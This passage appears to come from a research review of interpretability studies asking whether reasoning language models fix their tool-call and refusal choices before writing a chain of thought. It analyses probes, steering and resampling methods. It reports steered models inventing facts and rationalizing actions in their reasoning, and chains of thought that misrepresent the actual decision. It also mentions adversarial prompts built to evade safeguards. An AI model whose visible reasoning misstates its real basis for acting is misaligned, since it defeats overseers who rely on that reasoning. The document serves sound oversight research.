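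The most basic way to test what a probe's success shows is to train a classifier on the text of the prompt alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this to check probes that detect unsafe prompts. It turns each prompt into a list of word counts, giving less weight to words that occur in most prompts, and fits a logistic regression to those counts. The probe is also a logistic regression, but it uses activations instead of words. If the text classifier predicts the choice about as well as the probe does, the probe's success is not evidence of anything beyond the wording of the prompt.

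Text classifiers can sometimes match linear probes. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, the linear probe usually predicted success better than word counts did, but on programming tasks with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the word counts did at least as well, scoring about 0.83 against the probe's 0.81.

A probe's result is less conclusive when it beats the text classifier than when it loses to it. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to identify which capability a query calls for, and tested them on 220 queries with misleading surface cues. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes beat word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points. But they were predicting a property of the query, not a choice by the model. A probe can do much better than word counts on such a task simply because the model's activations capture the prompt's meaning better than word counts do. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) compares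 its probes with stronger text representations, and still cautions that beating them would not show that the text lacks the information.

Random labels test whether a probe is learning too much by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in a vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. The probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's label. If a probe does nearly as well on this control task as on the real one, its success on the real task is weak evidence of how the model organizes information.

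A simpler version of Hewitt and Liang's control shuffles the labels across the training examples. When each request occurs only once, this mainly catches leaks between training and test data and flukes in small samples. A closer equivalent would give every tool an arbitrary label and test whether the probe could learn these labels. If it could, the probe might also be learning, for each tool, whether the model usually calls it.

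Matched prompts would test more directly what the probe detects. An experimenter could keep the request for "Baby Shark" and swap the volume function for a playback function, or collect requests where a listed tool is only partly suitable. If the probe still predicted the model's choice on these borderline requests, a crude difference between matching and non-matching tools couldn't explain its success.

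The strictest test would be to predict different outcomes from the same prompt, since no feature of the prompt could explain a success. Runs of the same prompt are identical at the last prompt token, so this is possible only once they start to differ, at the first sampled token. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) applies this test to agents exposed to prompt injections and finds that the reasoning contributes to the decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that sampling one chain per prompt is not enough to support causal claims about reasoning.

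### Which controls the studies ran

Studies of refusal have used some of these controls. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that models tend to refuse by mistake. They used logistic regression on the activations at the first token of the chain to predict whether the final response would be a refusal. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95 when they scored harmful and harmless requests separately, and 0.90 to 0.97 when they pooled them.

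The table compares the controls that four studies describe alongside their main probe results.

| Study | Classifier on prompt text | Random labels | Narrower or matched prompts | Several runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Cox and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Ri and colleagues | No, only the first generated token | No | Harmful and harmless scored separately | Yes, in a separate experiment |
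| *Why2Speak* | Yes | Yes | Yes, within one type of situation | No |

The separate scores of Ri and colleagues are an improvement, because a probe can't score well among harmful requests just by detecting that they are harmful. It could still score well by detecting how harmful each one is. Qwen3-8B complied with about 87% of the harmful requests, so it may have refused mainly the most blatant ones.

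Their text control is weaker than it looks because it used only the first token the model generated. Its pooled AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60, which rules out predicting the outcome from the opening word of the chain, but the control doesn't test whether the wording of the request predicts it. For Olmo-3-7B-Think the AUROC was exactly 0.500, as we would expect if practically every chain opened with the same word.

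Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 positions through the request. Prediction was weak through most of the request and improved sharply near the end. They suggest that the model consolidates the outcome there and then carries it into the visible thinking. The late rise counts against a probe that only reacts to individual alarming words, since these can occur anywhere. But a judgment about the request as a whole would also appear late, because the model hasn't seen the whole request until then. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts may be clear enough for the model to decide correctly without deliberating, and they rely on further experiments for their claims about the chain of thought.

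*Why2Speak* shows how much difference the controls can make. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to speak up in a group conversation. In the mixed data, the moments that called for speaking mostly came from differently constructed texts than those that called for silence, so a probe could score well by recognizing the type of text. When the experimenters tested within a single type of situation, the probe's AUROC before the chain of thought was 0.664, compared with 0.631 for word counts. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

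The same activations were much better for identifying the kind of situation. A probe classified conversations by which of five problems they contained, such as a factual error or an undefined concept. Before the chain, its accuracy averaged over the five classes was 0.506, compared with 0.20 for guessing and about 0.29 for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the chain, its accuracy had fallen to 0.335, while the model's choice had become easy to predict. The early activations apparently contained a fair amount of information about the situation but little that a linear probe could read as a choice.

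This is one small study with synthetic conversations, and the result was not entirely stable. On complete conversations instead of short reconstructed ones, the probe found a modest early signal that the text alone did not provide. Tool calls may also be different, because word counts are probably a poor guide to whether a tool suits a request. Esakkiraja and colleagues' probes might well beat word counts by a wide margin. That would be good evidence that the model compares the request with the tools before it starts to write, but weaker evidence that it has already chosen.

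### Replies to the objections

Cheng and colleagues' probe for tool calls was distinct from their probe for need, which is some evidence that the models represent the action itself. Those models wrote no chain of thought before acting, but a similar comparison might work for reasoning models. If two reasoning models make different choices on the same requests, the text they share can't explain the difference. Researchers could check whether each model's state predicts its own choices better than it predicts the other model's choices. If it does, that would show that the probe detects something specific to the model, but it wouldn't prove that the model decided early.

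Cox and colleagues accept much of the objection about features but argue that it matters less than it seems. When they converted their probe directions into scores over the model's vocabulary, the top words were mostly general concepts such as "impossible" rather than answer labels. They conclude that the model represents a concept like implausibility rather than "my answer is A". They still think it reasonable to call that concept the "pre-committed answer" if it is active and an observer can infer the answer from it alone.

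Calling this concept a commitment seems too generous. An observer can infer from "no listed tool plays audio" that a sensible assistant will decline, but the model may not have made that inference. The concept is a commitment only if the model will act on it regardless of what it writes next.

Steering is the stronger reply, because it tests whether the model uses the information. Esakkiraja and colleagues changed many actions by steering along their tool-call direction, while steering along a true-or-false direction from an unrelated logic task changed none. The tool-call direction therefore affects what the model does, but a feature of the prompt can do that too. If steering makes the model represent the volume function as suitable for playing a song, the model may reason from that false premise to a call. The steered chain in the song example reads much like this. The changed actions therefore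 don't show that the direction encodes the outcome, or that the chain played no part in producing it. Cox and colleagues take no position on whether their own steering edits an early commitment.

The early-decision studies may be easiest to defend as evidence for a weaker claim. Esakkiraja and colleagues partly frame their question as whether a "strong action tendency" exists before visible reasoning begins, and their probes are much better evidence for such a tendency than for a finished decision. The tendency would still be important. If a model calls a tool in 95 out of 100 runs of a request, a chain of thought that treats both options as evenly matched gives a false impression of how open the choice was. An operator who wants to intercept a harmful action can also use an accurate forecast whether or not the model has already decided.

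However, an average score doesn't show which requests have such a tendency. In the first version of the worked example, 600 requests have a complete tendency and 400 have none, and an AUROC of 0.92 describes neither group. The requests with no tendency are also likely to be the borderline ones, where a reader would most want to know whether the chain of thought determined the choice.

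## Altering the internal state and watching the reasoning and the action

Steering can show whether a model uses what a probe detects. Esakkiraja and colleagues' tool-call results are the best evidence that an early leaning affects what a reasoning model does, but it is hard to tell from them when the choice forms.

### The size of the push

Both main studies use a difference of means as the steering vector. For tool calls, the vector is **v** = **μ**₊ − **μ**₋, where **μ**₊ and **μ**₋ are the average activations at the last prompt token for runs with and without a call. Adding α**v** is called "injection" when α is positive and "suppression" when it is negative. At α = 1, injection would move the average no-call activation to the average call activation. Esakkiraja and colleagues used magnitudes of 4, 8 and 12 for α, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where they used 10, 20 and 30. If the formula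 is taken literally, even their smallest shift was four times the difference between the two averages.

The actual change to the activations may have been smaller than the formula implies. They say they needed larger values for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL because its activations are larger there, but a plain difference of means would normally grow with the activations anyway. The adjustment makes more sense if they first scaled the vector to a fixed length, a step their formula doesn't show. For comparison, *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* uses the same kind of vector to switch between tools and multiplies the raw difference by only 0.7 in its main tests. A large change can still show what a direction does, but the further it takes the model from any state that occurs naturally, the less it shows about ordinary runs.

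### How often the action changed

For each model, benchmark and direction, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the model on 100 requests that they had not used to train the probe or compute the vector. They tested injection on requests where the model normally made no call, and suppression on requests where it normally made one. The table gives the results at the strongest setting. The last two columns show the average number of reasoning tokens the model wrote without steering, separately for requests where steering changed the action and requests where it did not.

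| Model and benchmark | Push | Flip rate with thinking | Flip rate without thinking | Unsteered chain, action changed | Unsteered chain, action unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Suppress | 49% | 18% | 537 | 208 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Inject | 62% | 29% | 420 | 158 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Suppress | 26% | 20% | 442 | 266 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Inject | 53% | 27% | 431 | 307 |
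| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Suppress | 11% | not available | 1,062 | 678 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Inject | 21% | not available | 542 | 261 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Suppress | 58% | not available | 623 | 259 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Inject | 79% | not available | 716 | 709 |

With thinking on, the flip rate ranges from 11% to 79%, though the abstract gives 7% to 79%. The chain lengths in the first row come from a count of 45 flips, not 49. For Qwen3-4B, a stronger push always changed more actions. GLM-Z1-9B's actions were much harder to change on When2Call, where tripling the strength of suppression left the flip rate at around 10%.

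The true-or-false direction, which came from a set of logic problems called ProntoQA, was of similar size but changed no actions, so the tool-call vector must be doing more than disturbing the model. If each control run covered 100 requests, a result of zero would put the true rate below about 3% and make it unlikely that GLM-Z1-9B's 10% is just variation between runs. However, this is only one control direction, and the model may not use it when choosing whether to call a tool. Several random directions would make a stricter control.

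The flips are less clear as evidence about early decisions. Esakkiraja and colleagues take a changed action as evidence that the early choice influences behavior. When the action stays the same, they suggest the early choice was too strong for the extra reasoning to change. If both outcomes count in favor of an early decision, the flip rate can't test whether there was one.

The probe's confidence also did not predict which choices would hold under suppression. For the salon request, the probe gave a tool call a probability close to 1. Under suppression, the model's chain of thought became almost three times as long and considered at length whether the city needed a state after it, and the model ended by asking the user for more details. For a request about the weather in Quintana Roo, the probe's probability was 1.00. The chain of thought grew to about 3.6 times its usual length, with similar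 doubts about whether the function accepts a state instead of a city, but the model still made the call.

### Why thinking makes the model easier to steer

At the strongest steering setting, Qwen3-4B changed its action more often with thinking than without it in all four comparisons. If the chain of thought only justified a choice the model had already made, we would expect steering to work about as well without it. The natural explanation is that steering works partly by changing what the model writes in its chain of thought, which then makes the new action more likely.

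Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Sparks of Rationality* when they added vectors associated with emotions to language models' activations. They gave the models decisions from behavioral economics, such as whether to take a guaranteed $5 or a 10% chance of $100. In Qwen3-4B with thinking on, a fear vector made the model more cautious about gambles, although its choices still depended on the expected payoff. Without thinking, they report, steering had largely superficial effects on many tasks. In several tasks, steering only the thinking had broadly similar effects to steering throughout. In those tasks, at least, changing the decision did not require steering either the state before the chain or the final answer.

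The tool-call results may have other explanations. Esakkiraja and colleagues added the vector at every step, so they added it hundreds more times before the action in a run with 400 reasoning tokens than in a run with none. The vector may also work better with thinking on, if they computed it from runs in that mode.

The same problem affects the chain lengths in the table. In all eight comparisons, the requests where steering changed the action had longer chains before steering. The difference was at least 40% in seven comparisons and about 1% in the other. A model probably reasons longer when a request is less clear-cut, so steering may mostly have changed choices that were less settled from the start. But steering was also applied more times in longer chains, and that alone might have made the actions easier to change.

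Steering only the first 100 reasoning tokens of every run could separate these explanations, because all chains longer than that would be steered the same number of times. Another option would be to sample each request ten times without steering and check whether the flips come mainly from requests that already had mixed outcomes. If they do, the flip rates mostly reflect the requests where an early decision is least likely.

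### How the reasoning changes

In a steered run, the experimenter knows why the action changed, which is normally hidden. The chain of thought doesn't mention the added vector, so the reasons in it can't be the whole explanation. Esakkiraja and colleagues used two language models as judges, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare steered and unsteered responses at the strongest setting and sort the differences into six categories. The table shows four of the eight conditions and counts only runs where the action changed and both judges chose the same category.

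| Change in the steered response | Qwen3-4B, When2Call, inject | Qwen3-4B, When2Call, suppress | GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL, inject | GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL, suppress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues fluently for the new action | 0 | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| Invents facts, default values or user intent | 53 | 0 | 23 | 2 |
| Admits an obstacle, then dismisses it on weak grounds | 5 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Hedges and re-evaluates much more | 0 | 18 | 0 | 2 |
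| Wavers between actions | 0 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| No meaningful difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 58 | 27 | 47 | 39 |

When the intervention pushed the model towards a tool call, the chain of thought usually contained an invented justification for the call. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, this happened in 53 of the 58 agreed cases. Esakkiraja and colleagues call this rationalization and conclude that in these cases the chain of thought justifies a decision already made.

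The choice of requests probably explains part of this result. The injection tests used only requests where the model normally makes no call. In about a third of the When2Call items that shouldn't lead to a call, the user has left out information the tool needs, and in another 40% no available tool can answer the request. To call a tool anyway, the model almost has to make up a missing value or assume the user meant something else, and the judges were told to count both as invented support. It is still notable that the model argued for the call, since it could have made the call without an argument. But the rate of invention would probably be much lower on borderline requests where a call is defensible.

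Suppression doesn't require the model to invent anything, because it can nearly always find some reason to hesitate. In Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the chains mostly became longer and more doubtful. In GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, the most common change was wavering, where the chain begins by arguing for one action and then shifts. The steered chain for the song request also starts by noting that the volume function doesn't fit, and only later argues for using it. If the push had simply swapped one early decision for another, we would expect these chains to favor the new action from the first sentence, so the push seems to be acting while the model reasons.

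The judging has some weaknesses. The prompt identified the steered response and the direction of the push, which could have led the judges to look for signs of steering. A fairer test would hide which response was steered. Esakkiraja and colleagues also compare the judges' agreement with a chance level of 1 in 36, but two judges choosing at random among six categories would agree 1 time in 6. This error makes little difference, because the judges agreed on 62% to 93% of cases, depending on the condition.

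Cox and colleagues examined whether a steered model's new answer follows from its written reasoning. They steered their five instruction-tuned models towards the wrong answer on questions the models had answered correctly. When the answer changed, they used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to judge whether the chain of thought contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed from its premises.

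If a premise is false but the conclusion follows, they call this confabulation. In one example, a model pushed towards "yes" on a sports question wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then reasoned correctly from that premise. If the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow, they call it non-entailment. Gemma 2 2B stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. If a premise is false and the conclusion doesn't follow, they call it hallucination.

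Cox and colleagues use these patterns to answer two objections. One is that a strong push may just break the model's reasoning, leaving it to guess. They reply that confabulated chains are coherent, with false premises that fit the new answer, which a broken model could hardly produce. This is convincing for the confabulated chains, but they made up only 47 of a random sample of 200 judged chains with changed answers. Another 40 were non-entailments, and the judge called five sound. The remaining 108 were hallucinations, in which the reasoning was both false and illogical, as we would expect if the push had partly broken the model. Hallucination also became more common as the push grew stronger.

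Their control experiment is a better reply. For each question, they steered instead along a random direction, perpendicular to the probe direction and of the same length. This also changed many answers, but the effect generally leveled off at about 50%, which is how often a model would change its answer if it picked at random between two options. Steering along the probe direction changed more answers in every pairing of model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random steering affected them less. The control questions included some that the models had got wrong, where answers are probably less stable, so if anything the comparison understates the difference.

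The other objection is that steering changes the content of the chain, which then changes the answer. Cox and colleagues think the non-entailment cases count against this, since the answer changes although the written premises still support the old one. But they also added the vector while the model was writing its answer, which may have raised the score of the wrong answer then. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins. Until someone does that, a case like the limes shows that the answer can differ from the one the chain supports, but not that the model chose the answer before writing the chain.

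### A reasoning model that was hard to steer

Cox and colleagues repeated the steering on gpt-oss-20b and found that it had a negligible effect compared with random pushes, even on anachronisms, the one task where their probe predicted this model's answers well. They speculate that a reasoning model's answer depends less on the early direction and more on the text of its chain, because training rewards chains that lead to correct answers.

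If this is right, it seriously undermines the idea that reasoning models generally decide before they reason. The early state would contain information that predicts the answer well but that the model barely uses. This would also fit Okcu and colleagues' maze experiment, where a different chain of thought easily changed the same model's move but steering did not.

Another possible explanation is the model's design. In gpt-oss-20b, a routing step sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and steering may change which experts a token goes through. Esakkiraja and colleagues left this model out of their steering tests for that reason, saying it needs a different technique. Cox and colleagues similarly concede that their method may not be enough to control reasoning models. Steering Qwen3-4B on the anachronism and sports questions would test this explanation,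 since steering clearly works on that model. If steering changed its tool calls but not its answers, the difference would have to come from the kind of choice.

### When the push happens

Neither of the two main studies changed the pre-generation state alone. Esakkiraja and colleagues added their vector both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote. Cox and colleagues added theirs only after the prompt, so they never changed the state from which they had read the answer. Both teams took their vector from the last prompt token, but that doesn't determine when the vector affects the model. A vector that means "use the tool" could influence the model at the three-hundredth reasoning token even if the model had decided nothing at the start.

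A cleaner experiment would change the activations at the last prompt token, stop, and let the model reason and act without further interference. If the action changed, the pre-generation state would have influenced it. But the effect could still go through the chain of thought, so the experimenter would also have to exchange chains between steered and unsteered runs. Let *P*(*s*, *c*) be the probability of a tool call when the model has state *s* and chain *c*, where 0 means that the state or chain comes from an ordinary run and 1 means that it comes from a run with the edited state. Then:

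- *P*(1, 1) − *P*(0, 0) is the total effect of the edit.
- *P*(1, 0) − *P*(0, 0) is its effect when the text of the chain stays the same.
- *P*(0, 1) − *P*(0, 0) is the effect of the changed text alone.

Suppose the model never calls the tool in ordinary runs but calls it in 60% of runs after the edit. If the edited model still makes the call in 55% of runs when given the chain from an ordinary run, the early state affects the action almost regardless of what the chain contains. If it makes the call in only 5% of those runs, but an unedited model given the edited run's chain makes it in 55%, the early state affects the action by changing the reasoning. The published flip rates are compatible with either result. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports part of this comparison for refusal. Steering produced 94% compliance when the model wrote a new chain but only 39% when the chain was fixed.

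The edit would have to be at the right depth, as *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* shows by steering only once, at the last prompt token. Its main test tries to switch each of 15 tools to each of the others, for a total of 210 pairs. Eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters named the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs when steered, and in at most 1% without steering. Random vectors of the same length switched no more than three of the 210 pairs.

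These models wrote no chain of thought that could have changed their choice, because the prompt already contained the opening of a tool call and the next words had to be the tool's name. The main test also applied the push at the last layer, where it can affect only the first token of the output. When the experimenters tried to switch a weather request from a tool called get_weather to one called get_news, the model wrote "get", as it would have anyway, and then completed the original name because the later tokens depended on the unedited prompt.

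In a reasoning model, editing the last layer's activations could change only the first word of the chain of thought. Editing the middle layers could do more, because every later token can draw on the edited activations in the layers above. On three models, pushing the middle-layer activations towards a tool switched more calls than just raising the score of the tool's name. This suggests that part of the choice between tools forms before the model computes its output, at least in models that answer immediately.

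Even a middle-layer edit would leave the rest of the prompt intact. In the song example, the model could still look back at the tool list while reasoning and find no playback function. If the action didn't change, the early state might have had no influence, or the model might have worked out the original answer again from the prompt. An edit that changed the action would therefore be more informative than one that didn't.

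*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes an experiment close to this one, although its aim was to find a better way to control models, not to look for early decisions. Zhu and Zhu steered only the last prompt token, or five tokens starting there, and then let the model continue on its own. They tested two sizes each of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 on refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness and the format of answers to mathematics problems. This brief steering often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, with less damage to the model's other abilities.

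The format tests matter most here, because the effect appears only after the model has worked through the problem. In one, the model had to give its final answer in plain text instead of the boxed notation that models tend to use for mathematics. Brief edits to the model's internal state, made at or just after the end of the prompt, could still influence the format of the final answer. The early state can therefore keep its influence long after reasoning begins.

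A tool call is a harder case, and the format tests don't show whether an early push would last through the reasoning that precedes one. Working through a mathematics problem gives a model no reason to reconsider the format of its answer. In the song request, however, the model reasons directly about whether the volume function can play a song, and its conclusion could undo the push.

Zhu and Zhu also leave open how the effect of steering lasts. Steering might create an internal state that persists, or it might change the first few words, which then guide the rest. In one of their examples, a model steered at the last prompt token begins its response with "Sorry" and goes on to refuse without further steering. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) found that early steering could change the most likely first token of an answer from a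 number to "Let", a common opening for step-by-step working. If steering works by changing the opening words, pasting the original chain of thought back in would remove most of its effect.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) shows that the effect of steering can depend heavily on the stage at which it is applied. The study steers a model that assesses hazards from images, first describing what it perceives and then reasoning about it. Steering only the description stage reproduced nearly the whole effect on how many of the "Red" hazards the model identified. Steering only the reasoning, with the description and retrieved background held fixed, produced 5.6% of the effect. This looks like the opposite of what Tak and colleagues found, but their model had no separate description to hold fixed. Once the evidence is written down, steering the reasoning may do little to change the conclusion. In the tool-call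 experiments, the model describes the request and the tools within its chain of thought, so steering could change that description as well as the reasoning based on it.

### Following the computation inside a model

Another way to study timing is to trace how a model's internal features, patterns in its activations that correspond to concepts, lead to an output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. As Esakkiraja and colleagues summarize one result, Claude plans rhyme words before it completes a line of poetry. The model represents the rhyme word before writing the words that lead up to that rhyme.

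This is a clear case of a model writing text to fit an ending it has already planned, but the plan covers only a single line. A poet who wants a rhyme also has to think of the last word early, whereas a tool call doesn't require the model to choose before comparing the request with the tools. The case therefore shows that language models can plan ahead, but not that they do so over hundreds of tokens of reasoning.

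In another of the Anthropic cases, which is closer to the question, the model was given a problem with a suggested answer and worked backwards from the suggestion to produce steps that would lead there. Cox and colleagues describe this as the answer coming directly from the prompt and not from the intermediate chain of thought. The order is unusually clear because the suggested answer was in the prompt before the model wrote anything, and the researchers could trace its influence on the steps. But the user supplied that answer, whereas in the song example the prompt contains a request and a list of tools, and the model still has to work out what to do with them. Tracing a tool choice in a similar way, from the end of the prompt through the chain of thought to the action, could show whether the model's early leaning affects the action directly or only through what the model writes.

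## Resampling the reasoning to see whether the choice changes

Resampling addresses the same question without using the model's activations. If a model fixes its choice before the chain of thought, all the chains it might write from one prompt should end in the same choice. Two studies have used resampling to examine how reasoning models refuse harmful requests, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Yamaguchi and colleagues find that the chain affects whether a model refuses, whereas Ri and colleagues find that thinking rarely changes the outcome.

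### Three prompts, five chains, five responses

Suppose a model writes five chains of thought for each of three prompts, then five responses after each chain. That gives 25 responses per prompt. We score a response 1 if the model complies and 0 if it refuses.

| Prompt | Compliant responses after each chain | Total variance | Variance between chains | Variance within chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
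| A | 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On prompts A and B, the model complies in 10 of 25 responses, so the total variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Let *q* be the share of compliant responses after a particular chain. The formula used earlier to separate requests from runs splits this total into Var(*q*), the variance between chains, and E[*q*(1 − *q*)], the average variance among responses to the same chain.

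For prompt A, *q* is 0 after three chains and 1 after two, so all the variance lies between chains, and the chain settles what the model will do. For prompt B, *q* is 0.4 after every chain, so the choice is still undecided when the chain ends and depends on how the response happens to begin. The model had not settled its choice before the chain on either prompt.

Prompt C tells us nothing about timing, since the model may have reasoned its way to a refusal in every chain.

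Real results are messier because five responses are a small sample. If each response to prompt B independently had a 40% chance of complying, some chains would get one compliant response and others three or four. On average, about a sixth of the variance would appear to lie between chains by chance alone.

### How much the chain explains

Yamaguchi and colleagues collected 1,946 prompts from five safety benchmarks, ranging from plainly harmful to borderline. For the five-by-five test, they added 500 more borderline prompts because some models, especially gpt-oss-20b, refused so many of the original prompts. A language model graded each response without seeing the chain of thought. A refusal scored 0, and a compliant response scored higher the more specific and convincing it was, up to 1.

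Three of their four models are distilled, meaning they learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output. The exception is gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning and taught to reason about written safety policies. The table gives the average score and the average standard deviation, first over all responses to a prompt and then over the responses that follow a single chain of thought.

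| Model | Average score | Spread for a prompt | Spread for a prompt and chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain of thought reduces the spread of responses in every model. In gpt-oss-20b the spread falls by 93%, so this model's response is almost certain once the chain is written. The other three models keep at least half of their spread. Some of what remains may be unrelated to refusal, since two compliant responses can differ in how specific they are.

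Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that models don't make their refusal decisions solely before the chain begins. The averages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a standard deviation computed from five responses tends to be smaller than one computed from 25. Even if the chain had no effect, the standard deviation would fall by about 13% on a prompt where the model complies 40% of the time, and by about 38% on one where it complies 10% of the time. Qwen3-8B's fell by 38%. Shuffling the 25 responses at random among the five chains and repeating the calculation would show how much of each drop comes from the smaller sample rather than the chain.

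Individual prompts are much stronger evidence. If ten compliant responses out of 25 were spread at random across five chains, prompt A's clean pattern would occur about once in 330,000 tries. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 prompts with close to this pattern for each of the two models they went on to study in detail. On those prompts, the choice was settled during the chain.

### Resampling sentence by sentence

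To find where the outcome becomes fixed, Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted a method from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) for identifying important steps in reasoning. They split a chain into sentences and had the model continue from the prompt alone, then from the prompt plus one sentence, then plus two, and so on. From each starting point, the model wrote the rest of the chain and a response ten times. If the ten continuations lead to different outcomes after three sentences but the same outcome after four, the fourth sentence probably determined the outcome.

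They ran this on 32 prompts for each of two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They drew the prompts at random from those where the standard deviation was at least 0.43 across all responses and at most 0.03 within a chain. With clear-cut scores and five complete chains, only a three-to-two split like prompt A's meets both limits. The selection makes sense because a prompt where every chain ends alike can't show where the choice forms. But it guarantees that the chain mattered, so the results show where a choice forms when it forms in the chain, but don't measure how often that happens.

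In the DeepSeek model, the endings converged very early, often after the first sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, they converged gradually over the chain.

The DeepSeek result surprised Yamaguchi and colleagues, who had expected something more like solving a mathematics problem step by step. They then took opening sentences from the model's own chains of thought and had it finish each one 15 times. For one request about committing a crime, the average score was 0.98 when the model was "trying to figure out" how someone might do it in the opening sentence, and 0.00 when the opening was that "someone is asking me" how to do it. The same two sentences gave 1.00 and 0.13 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same larger model.

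They report 28 such openings for six requests. Nine describe a user or someone else asking, and none of these had an average score above 0.07. In 14 others, the model takes up the task as if it were its own, and the average scores range from 0.18 to 0.99. The first sentence does not always settle the outcome. Twelve of the 28 openings had an average between 0.1 and 0.9, usually because some endings complied and others refused.

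Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain the contrast between the two models. A student model that copies finished chains of thought may learn what deliberation looks like without learning to use it. They also point out that the models differ in size (8 billion versus 20 billion parameters), so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

They also looked for the choice in the activations. For each model, they computed two refusal directions, one from the tokens at the end of the prompt and one from the tokens of the chain. Each direction **r** is the difference between the model's average activations for refusals and for compliance. They then removed each direction from every layer and position by replacing each activation vector **x** with **x** − **r̂**(**r̂**·**x**), where **r̂** is **r** scaled to length 1. On 24 requests that all four models normally refused,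 average scores rose to between 0.50 and 0.89 with the chain direction removed and between 0.29 and 0.82 with the prompt direction removed.

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the chain direction worked far better (0.89, against 0.29 for the prompt direction), which is consistent with the choice forming in the opening words of the chain. In the other three models, the prompt direction did slightly better. Because the edit applied to both the prompt and the chain, neither result shows when the model made its choice. The edits also typically lowered scores on ordinary reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%, and the prompt direction left 40% of gpt-oss-20b's chains unfinished.

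### Which position the refusal probe reads

Ri and colleagues state in their abstract that a probe can predict refusal or compliance with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 "before any visible thinking". But the probe, as they define it, reads the final-layer activations at the first token of the thinking text, after that token has been sampled and the model has processed it. This is one step later than the pre-generation state that Esakkiraja and colleagues used for tool calls.

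The extra token probably matters little, because it barely predicts the outcome and the probes within the request already predicted it well by the end of the request. Most of the signal is therefore present before the first random draw, although the earlier doubts about what such a probe detects still apply.

The probe may also partly detect the opening the model is about to write, because the final layer at that position feeds directly into the scores for the second token. If chains that begin by describing the user's request usually end in refusal, a strong tendency towards that opening would predict refusal even though the model has not yet reasoned about the request.

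The probe is also less accurate than the abstract suggests. Its balanced accuracy ranges from 76% to 88% across the models, and the abstract gives only the upper end. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's success rates on refusals and on compliant responses.

Ri and colleagues also measured how well the activations separate refusal from compliance at each position in the chain. They divided the squared distance between the average refusal state and the average compliance state by the total variance within the two groups. In all four models, and in five others they checked, this ratio starts high, falls through the body of the chain and recovers at the end. But tokens in the middle of a chain differ much more from one another than first or last tokens do, and this extra variance lowers the ratio by itself. The dip is therefore poor evidence that the models become less decided in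 the middle of the chain.

### Whether later thinking changes the outcome

Ri and colleagues used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly adversarial prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and 2,885 harmless ones. For each prompt they sampled eight chains, cut each chain at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight responses from every cut. They measured disagreement as the average of 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of refusals among the eight responses. This value is 0 when the responses all agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut in every model, and it kept falling at later cuts. They conclude that the model mostly follows through on a choice it made early, and that the rest of the chain largely serves as rationalization.

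An average near 0.2 would result if every chain, once cut, gave the minority outcome about 5% of the time, or if roughly three quarters of the chains were completely settled and the rest had even odds.

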